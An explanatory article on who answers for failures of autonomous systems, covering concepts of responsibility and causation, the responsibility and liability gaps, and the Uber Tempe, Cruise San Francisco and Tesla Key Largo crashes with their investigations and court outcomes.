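# Accountability for autonomous systems: engineering records, investigation, certification and liability when a learned system fails

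## What does it mean to answer for a failure?

Accountability for autonomous systems is the question of who must explain, put right and pay for the harm when a machine that acts without a person deciding each action injures someone or damages something. Driverless cars have made this a practical question because courts and regulators have to deal with their crashes on public roads. It also arises for robots, aircraft, medical software and software agents (programs built on a language model that use tools and accounts to pursue a goal over many steps).

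Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is the narrower legal obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Either can exist without the other, since a company may settle with a victim without ever explaining what went wrong, or explain everything to a regulator and owe the victim nothing.

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) treats autonomy as a spectrum. A driverless car is near the top because it both decides and acts. Advisory software that recommends a treatment but leaves the doctor to give it is near the bottom. Many of these systems contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer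 wrote. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of verification and robotics researchers, describes rule-based designs as often more transparent and easier to verify, and learned ones as typically more scalable. Scalability gives developers a reason to use learned components despite their drawbacks.

The developer designs and trains the system, the operator runs it in service, and the user rides in it, orders from it or otherwise relies on it. One company can be both developer and operator. The developer may appear in statutes as a "manufacturer" or "provider", and the operator is a "deployer" in the EU's AI Act.

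With cars, a person's role depends on how much of the driving the machine does. Engineers grade this on the six-level scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 (no automation), Level 1 (driver assistance) and Level 2 (partial automation), a person still does part or all of the driving, including watching the road. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system does all of it, but a person must take over on request. A Level 4 system (high automation) does not need anyone to take over, but it works only within its operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather and tasks for which its developer designed it. Level 5 (full automation) covers any conditions that a human driver could manage, according to Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate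 at several levels in a single trip. It also describes the role that the design gives a person, whatever that person actually does, so someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

### Four senses of "responsible"

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four senses of responsibility: causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility.

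In an invented example, a driverless delivery van with nobody aboard crosses a town on a wet winter evening. Road salt has crusted over its front camera. A woman steps off the kerb carrying a large flat box, the van's detector labels her a road sign, and the van brakes too late and breaks her leg. The fleet company that operates the van had agreed to clean the cameras daily, but its depot had missed a week of cleaning. The fleet's remote supervisor was watching twelve vans and had lost the link to this one a few seconds before the crash. A separate developer supplied the driving system.

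The depot, the developer, the detector, the salt and the woman herself are all responsible in the causal sense. Porter and colleagues set a low threshold for this kind of responsibility, under which an actor has to be a cause of the outcome but need not be the main one. Meeting that threshold does not establish blame.

Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The fleet company's task was to clean the camera, and it probably also had a legal duty of care towards people in the street. The supervisor's task was to watch twelve vans and take over one of them at a moment's notice, which looks unachievable. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties, and they give instant human takeover of an autonomous vehicle as an example of an unrealistic demand. The detector's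 task was to spot pedestrians, but it could not have duties. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and Porter and colleagues deny that it is a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Companies are legal persons, so they can have legal duties, and most philosophers think they can have moral ones.

Legal liability needs more than a cause and a job description. A few terms matter here:

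- Negligence is liability for harm that someone caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty.
- Strict liability is liability that does not depend on proof of carelessness.
- A defect is the legal finding that a product was less safe than the law entitles people to expect (how courts decide this is a subject of its own).

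The woman could sue the fleet company in negligence over the skipped cleaning, or sue the developer, claiming that the driving system was defective. Her lawyer would probably start with the cleaning. Porter and colleagues work through a similar accident at sea, in which a crewless ship with salt on its cameras and no link to shore hits a crewed vessel and kills several seafarers. They point out that tracing the collision-avoidance system's failure to a particular person or company may be extremely complicated, so a claimant may prefer to pursue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras. If the woman made a similar choice, the court might hear very little about the van's detector.

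In their account, moral responsibility has two stages. An outcome is attributable to someone who was a cause of it, could practically have chosen otherwise (the control condition) and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences (the knowledge condition). That person is also accountable, meaning they deserve blame, if they fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe each other. The depot manager who skipped the cleaning plausibly meets all these conditions. The supervisor had no control over the van once the link dropped, so failing to stop it is not attributable to them, although they might have been able to raise an alarm some other way. It is harder to judge whether the developer's engineers meet the conditions.

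Being a cause of a failure is necessary for liability and for moral responsibility, but it is not sufficient for either. People easily forget this. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, advises its safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether because readers associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry can go too far, since investigators learn from accidents by finding causes.

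### What counts as a cause

Under the usual legal test, called the but-for test, a defendant's action caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works for most accidents but fails when more causes are present than the harm required. In the standard example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. By the but-for test, neither fire caused the damage, which judges have found absurd.

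Porter and colleagues adopt a test that avoids this. An event is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome, even if other sets of conditions could also have produced it. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the test from earlier work by Hart and Tony Honoré, and Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars considered Wright's version an improvement.

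To apply it to the van, we list a set of conditions that was enough for the collision: the salted lens, a detector that copes badly with blurred images, the woman's path and the van's speed. If the set is no longer enough when we remove the salted lens, the lens was a cause. The colour of the van's paint was not a cause, because any set that includes it would still be enough without it.

Suppose instead that the salt was so thick that even an excellent detector would have missed her, and the detector was so weak on people carrying boxes that it would have missed her through clean glass. The fleet company can say that cleaning would have made no difference, and the developer can say the same about better training. Under the but-for test, both are right. Under the other test, there are two sufficient sets, one containing the dirty lens and one containing the weak detector, and both failings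 are causes because each is necessary within its own set.

Courts do not always impose liability where this reasoning would support it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, when two *omissions* would each have been enough to cause the harm, Anglo-American courts mostly hold nobody liable. Skipping a cleaning round is an omission. Releasing a weak detector looks like an act, but a lawyer could redescribe it as a failure to train the detector properly. Much engineering fault can be described either way, so the distinction could matter a good deal in practice.

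Tests of this kind also count too many things as causes. The encyclopedia's example against the but-for test is that timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity were probably both necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada. Courts therefore also require "proximate" cause, which excludes harms that were too remote, too freakish or impossible to foresee. Learned components make foreseeability harder to judge.

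### Why learned components are hard cases

The case against the depot raises the same issues as one about an ordinary lorry with a filthy windscreen, and has nothing to do with machine learning. The case against the developer is more difficult, and Burton and colleagues trace the difficulty to three root causes: nobody can fully specify the environment, nobody can fully predict the system, and decisions have moved from people to the machine.

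City streets contain too many kinds of people, vehicles and behaviour for anyone to list, and any list would go out of date as new forms of transport arrive and people change how they walk and drive once driverless cars are around.

Burton and colleagues illustrate the system's unpredictability with hypothetical figures. A detector gives an object in one video frame an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which a person could not tell apart from the first, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being human and a 67% probability of being a road sign. It is also hard to work out why the probabilities changed.

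Engineers call this flicker, and it is still a problem. *COVTrack++* (2026), on tracking objects in video, describes objects that a detector finds with high confidence in one frame and low confidence in the next, even though they look almost the same. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), on reading traffic signs from a moving vehicle, lists motion blur, oncoming headlights and partly hidden signs among the causes. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025), on systems that map the road as the car drives, warns that flicker in parts of the map can make the car's predictions and plans change sharply and become unsafe.

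The usual remedy is a short memory. The sign reader in *Beyond Benchmarks* keeps the last five classifications of each sign and changes a settled label only on enough contrary evidence. *Albireo* (2026), a video detection system, keeps tracking an object through at most two consecutive missed frames, provided the last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5. A memory like this might have kept track of the woman through one bad frame, but it would have helped little if the bad frames continued. With a much longer memory, the system would go on predicting objects that it no longer has evidence for. Someone chose the limits of five classifications and two frames, and an engineer can be asked to defend ordinary design decisions like these even when nobody can fully predict the component they surround.

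A human driver used to catch many of the errors that a specification missed. With no driver aboard, the developer has to decide in advance what the van should do in every situation, including those with no fully safe option.

### How the root causes open three gaps

Burton and colleagues argue that these root causes produce a gap in specification, a gap in responsibility and a gap in liability.

The specification gap, also called the "semantic gap", is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have written down. Everyone wants a car to keep left of a solid line, but nearly everyone also wants it to cross the line to get round an obstacle when that is safe. Human drivers use judgement to decide when to cross. With machine learning, the developer can supply examples in place of rules, but must then show that the learned behaviour matches the intention, which is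 about as hard as writing the rules. In 2026, Farrell and colleagues still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Developers can shrink the gap by confining cars to mapped districts, adding different kinds of sensor, or having the car pull over when uncertainty is high. Each of these measures adds expense or makes the car less useful. Developers can also set out the remaining risks in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

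A responsibility gap arises when no person meets the usual conditions for moral blame for a harm. The developer's engineers did not choose to label the woman a road sign, and perhaps could not have foreseen it, so they seem to fall short of both the control and the knowledge conditions. But Burton and colleagues note that negligent ignorance is no excuse. If test results had shown the detector failing on people with large boxes, or if nobody had tested for it, much of the gap would close. Philosophers dispute whether any of it would remain.

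A liability gap arises when a victim bears the cost of a harm because the usual conditions for compensation are not met. Burton and colleagues explain it through English law. If an employee drives carelessly and injures someone, the employer has to pay even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule, known as vicarious liability, applies only if the employee committed a legal wrong. A van is not a legal person and cannot commit one, so the victim loses that claim when a company replaces its driver with an autonomous van. The victim can still sue the company for its own carelessness, but a company that follows the manufacturer's instructions will rarely have been careless. The woman has a claim because the depot skipped the cleaning. If the depot had done it, she would have had to prove a defect or negligence against the developer. Both are difficult to prove when the system's behaviour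 is learned, particularly if it changed after the product left the developer's hands.

This gap opens whenever a machine takes over an employee's work, whether or not the machine uses machine learning. The machine's unpredictability then makes the alternative claims harder to win. Because the gap does not depend on machine learning, a legislature can close it without addressing the other two. Britain's Parliament did so for automated vehicles in 2018 by making the insurer liable, but Burton and colleagues object that this left the gap open for delivery robots and all other systems.

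Keeping a person in the loop narrows the gaps but does not close them. Burton and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It uses only the electronic record, so it may recommend more fluid for a patient who, as a doctor can see, already has too much. A doctor who follows the advice carelessly is liable in the ordinary way. But a doctor who reasonably relied on the program was not negligent, and the patient may have nobody to claim against, even if a human colleague who gave the same advice would have been negligent.

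## Who has answered after real crashes?

Three American crashes have gone far enough through investigations and courts to show who is held responsible in practice. After the first, prosecutors won a conviction against a safety driver, a person paid to watch a self-driving test vehicle and take over when needed. After the second, a robotaxi company paid fines for leaving information out of its reports. After the third, a jury ordered a carmaker to pay $243 million, and the carmaker has appealed.

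### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 44 mph.

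| Seconds before impact | Label the software gave her | Path it predicted for her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None that crossed the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane, with the traffic |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Standing still and along the next lane, by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
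| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software mislabelled Herzberg and kept changing the label, the same flicker as in the example of the invented delivery van. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without that history it could not tell that she was moving, so it assumed that unknown objects stayed put and that vehicles and bicycles followed their lane. It could predict that someone would walk across the road away from a crosswalk only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

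The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking sharper than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the software delayed braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. It didn't warn the safety driver when the delay began. If the danger remained after that second, the car braked up to its limits only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently.

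The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, the British test centre Thatcham Research restaged the crash with a dummy and found that a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, worked out with Volvo which braking command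 should take priority, and left Volvo's system on, which suggests that the conflict could have been fixed earlier.

With the factory braking off and its own braking restricted, Uber depended heavily on the safety driver. Until the autumn of 2017, it had used two people per car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Cameras recorded the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 people breaking the rule against using phones. Uber therefore had good reason to know that the one safeguard it relied on was weak.

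The inward-facing camera showed Vasquez looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for nearly all of the last six seconds before the crash. A streaming service's records showed that a television programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip. She told the NTSB she had been using the car's tablet just beforehand, but the tablet's log had no entry from her at that time. Her lawyers later said instead that she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

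The video from the car's forward-facing camera was misleading. In it, Herzberg comes out of the dark about two seconds before impact, as though nobody could have seen her sooner. NTSB investigators who went to the site at the same time of night found that visibility was much better than it looked in the video. A police officer driving the same car towards a stand-in could see the stand-in from 637 feet away, although the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

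The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the Uber test-vehicle crash that killed Elaine Herzberg was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment". The finding also covered her failure to monitor the software, and attributed both failures to her looking at her own phone throughout the trip. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against their inattention as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Yet the board also wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer.

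Uber faced no criminal charge. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney of another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. The letter is dated 4 March 2019, more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, so Polk did not have the NTSB's final analysis of Uber's management. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme.

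Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses, in an amount to be decided later. Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second person, while the prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only".

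Both were right. Her job was to watch the road, and she was instead looking at a television programme or, by her own account, work messages. But she was the only person convicted, although Uber had made her the last safeguard after removing or restricting most of the others.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran taxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat, so when one badly injured a woman, there was no safety driver to prosecute. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by the engineering firm Exponent.

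On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away from a green light side by side. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal, 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car's learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 mph to 13.5 mph while she was crossing in front of it, although California's road rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Cruise car was tracking both her and the Nissan, and their predicted paths met, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them.

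The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. A camera on the Cruise car recorded that collision, but the car kept going at the same speed. About a second later the software lost track of her, then recognised her only now and then. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when she was 21.5 feet ahead. Exponent found that braking at that instant would have avoided her. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

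The car ran over her and stopped. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and one twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Her body made a front wheel spin, the software registered the wheel slip as a fault, and the car came to rest 8.8 seconds after it had first hit her. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

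Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of another crash. Cruise had built the car to seek one after a collision without waiting for human approval. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds and saw that the car was already moving. Koopman guesses, plausibly, that Cruise chose this design partly because its cars had drawn fierce criticism for stalling and blocking traffic.

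Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Quinn Emanuel stressed, correctly, that the crash would not have happened but for the Nissan. However, an event can have several such causes. The dragging would not have happened but for the decision to let the car move off by itself, and dealing with other people's bad driving is a large part of driving.

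Video revealed the dragging, and Cruise had several clips of different lengths. A 14-second clip, which reached Cruise within minutes, ended before the dragging began. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, describes what happened next. Cruise's staff saw news stories that blamed their car and left out the Nissan, and set about correcting the coverage. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, cut a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted on the company's chat channel that the car had moved forward after the crash, and confirmed to a colleague that the woman seemed to have been underneath. A full 45-second video was ready by then, but Cruise's system did not notify anyone about it until 6:28 a.m. More than 100 employees knew of the dragging before Cruise briefed its regulators later that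 day.

Cruise planned to play the full video at those briefings and let it "speak for itself". When staff met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, the internet connection was poor. The presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it did not see the dragging at its meeting with Cruise either. All but one of the Cruise employees at the California meeting remember playing the full video, and a forensic search of the presenter's computer could not establish whether they had.

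The written report is easier to judge. On its form, NHTSA asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the answer, and it went for approval to a deputy general counsel who had discussed the dragging that morning. Cruise's report left the dragging out, and in a follow-up about a week later Cruise said there were no updates. It did not mention the dragging in a written crash report to NHTSA until November, after General Motors had pressed it to do so. Oddly, NHTSA had held a copy of the full video since the afternoon of 3 October, so Cruise took the legal risk of filing a false report about something its regulator could already watch.

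The consequences for Cruise were mostly about disclosure:

- California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, accusing it of failing to disclose the dragging.
- NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).
- In November 2024 it admitted a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, as the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperated and set up a safety compliance programme.

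That admission is hard to reconcile with the report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired. The firm found that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators, but it had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and none of the regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports give the most favourable account possible.

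Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also recalled 950 cars. Press reports in 2024 put its settlement with the injured woman at between $8 million and $12 million. If that is right, the settlement was several times as large as the two federal fines, which were for Cruise's reporting, not its design.

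### Key Largo, April 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. According to CBT News, two people were standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

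This account comes from a lawsuit and is much less detailed than the other two. McGee was legally the driver and had plainly been careless. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla as well, arguing that it had designed Autopilot for controlled-access motorways, had let drivers use it elsewhere, and had done too little to make them pay attention. Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to dismiss the case before trial. Bloom sent the most important claims about Autopilot's design to the jury in a 70-page opinion, described in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

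The most damaging evidence concerned the detailed data that the car recorded around the time of the crash. Tesla had said that it did not have the data, but the plaintiffs' expert recovered them from the car's Autopilot computer, and they showed that the car had sent Tesla a copy soon after the crash. Tesla told the jury that it had handled the data clumsily but had not hidden them. Whether or not that is true, the plaintiffs got the data only because the computer had survived and they could pay somebody with the skill to read it. Few injured people could count on either. Rules on what a vehicle must record, and for whom, would make injured people less dependent on such luck.

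In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Together, these are Tesla's one-third share of a total loss of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

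Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and his eyes were off the road. After the verdict, Tesla asked Bloom for judgment in its favour, a new trial or a smaller award. It complained that the verdict went against "basic Florida tort law" and that Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

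Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues on its page about the case, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), that the verdict would wrongly require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects to the punitive damages, arguing that the jury held the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

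Electrek reported that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages, meaning Tesla's own share. The $200 million punitive award is 4.7 times that share, so the limit would reduce it to about $128 million. A limit of three times the victims' whole loss would not reduce the award, which is only about 1.6 times that loss. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

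Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, about a quarter of what the jury awarded. If it had accepted, the plaintiffs would have received their money years sooner, but the public would have heard no testimony about the missing data and no verdict on Autopilot's design. Tesla settled other Autopilot suits in 2026, so no jury will decide whether the design was at fault in those crashes. Settlements often keep the sum and the company's internal documents confidential, so the next victim's lawyer has to build a case without them.

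### The cases compared

| | Tempe, 2018 | San Francisco, 2023 | Key Largo, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person in the driver's seat | Safety driver, looking down | Nobody | Owner, looking for a phone |
| Company decision at issue | Holding back emergency braking, switching off Volvo's system, cutting two safety drivers to one | Letting the car move after a collision without human approval | Letting drivers use Autopilot beyond the roads it was designed for, with weak checks on attention |
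| Records that mattered | Driving log, inward-facing video, streaming records | 45-second video, written reports to NHTSA | Data recovered from the car's computer |
| Consequences for individuals | Endangerment conviction and three years' probation | Chief executive resigned, nine executives dismissed | Driver settled; jury found him 67% responsible |
| Consequences for the company | No criminal charge; settlement with the family | $2 million in federal fines, suspended permits, reported settlement of $8 million to $12 million | $243 million verdict, under appeal |

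These three cases are well known because somebody died or was severely injured and because detailed records survived. They cannot show how often anyone answers for an ordinary crash. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Tempe. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber. The published investigation does not cover who paid for the damage.

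The Key Largo case, Benavides, is also not a reliable guide to how juries treat Autopilot. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking, and Marquette University Law School notes that Benavides was the first such case with a victim outside the car. In another crash, in California in December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people, and prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter, NHPR reported. All of these crashes happened in the United States, under the laws of a few states. The same facts could lead to a different result in a country where an insurer has to pay first and argue about fault afterwards.

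## Is there a gap in responsibility?

Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether machines that learn cause harms for which nobody deserves blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that they do, and gave the problem its name. Matthias had been a programmer before turning to philosophy, and the argument starts from how engineers build such machines. It runs roughly as follows:

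1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act otherwise.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that knowledge and control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for harm when the machine works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it does not.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what it does in a particular case.
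4. Supervising the machine does not restore control if it has better information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow.
5. So for some harms nobody meets the conditions in premise 1, and holding anyone responsible would be unjust.

One example is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to improve. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted this wait.

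Premise 3 is most convincing for machines that keep learning after they are sold. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, add that copies of such a machine come to behave differently, so engineers can no longer test one copy to learn how the others will behave. Engineers may also be unable to distinguish a design error from something the machine learned later. A developer that finishes training before release can at least test the version it sells, although Matthias would reply that nobody can inspect a neural network's connections and determine what it knows or what it has failed to learn.

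The argument for a responsibility gap applies poorly to the Tempe crash. Uber's engineers wrote the rule that discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions and the rule that delayed braking for a second, and they could have worked out what each would do.

### Choosing to take the risk

In a footnote, Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point. Many critics consider it the main point, because even though nobody decided to strand the executive, somebody did decide to install a lift that was bound to make mistakes while it learned.

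The same reply comes up in the debate about autonomous weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if such a weapon committed a war crime, and rules out the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine in turn. Those who think the officer is responsible answer that an officer who sends a weapon on patrol controls whether anyone is at risk of being bombed by mistake, even without controlling which target it bombs. Anyone can see that there will be mistakes, even if nobody can foresee a particular one.

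This seems right, but it shows only that the officer has to justify taking the risk. The officer may not be to blame for the deaths, because the risk may have been reasonable and the precautions good. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) accept that sometimes nobody is to blame. They note that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that we tolerate this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would also tolerate such deaths from robots, provided that the failure rate is as low as the technology allows and the risk to each person is as small as possible.

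Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that nobody has yet settled which precautions are reasonable for learned systems, and that engineers should not settle this alone. Engineers may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect, while an informed outsider disagrees. Courts have faced this problem with doctors, and in negligence cases they have been moving away from relying only on the profession's opinion of what is acceptable.

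Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks there is too much responsibility rather than too little. He begins with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened, even if he can say only that he did his best. In Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, whether or not they were at fault.

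Many people can meet that condition at once. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer's software mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather and speeds the car up, and the owner has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither fault alone would have caused the crash, but each person must answer for all of it, because one person's responsibility does not reduce the other's. However, this is a weaker kind of responsibility than the one Matthias was worried about. The lorry driver can be fully answerable without deserving any blame, so Kiener's argument does little to close the gap in blame.

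### Organisations and habits of blame

A company can know and control things that no single employee knows or controls. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". It argues that software cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with people, with designers responsible for the architecture, deployers for where they put the system, and operators for checking its output.

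But dividing up the tasks does not guarantee that every harm falls within somebody's task. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about committees whose members judge options, such as job candidates, against several criteria. If the procedure always leaves at least one individual responsible for the outcome, and never fragments responsibility, then one member must decide everything. Although the result covers only a narrow kind of committee, it suggests that some outcomes without a responsible individual are a normal consequence of deciding things together. Such outcomes give us a reason to hold the organisation itself responsible. Though a company can pay a fine, blame may not work on it as it does on a person, because it has no conscience.

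Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the technology does not create any gap. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher John Danaher summarises the reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible. If we cannot, and the machine is not something we can sensibly blame, then there was never anyone to blame, so there is no gap.

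The second half of the dilemma leaves out a real change for the pedestrian. If a human driver had hit her in the same way, she might well have had someone to blame. She loses that when a machine takes over the driving, even if no rule of logic entitles her to a culprit.

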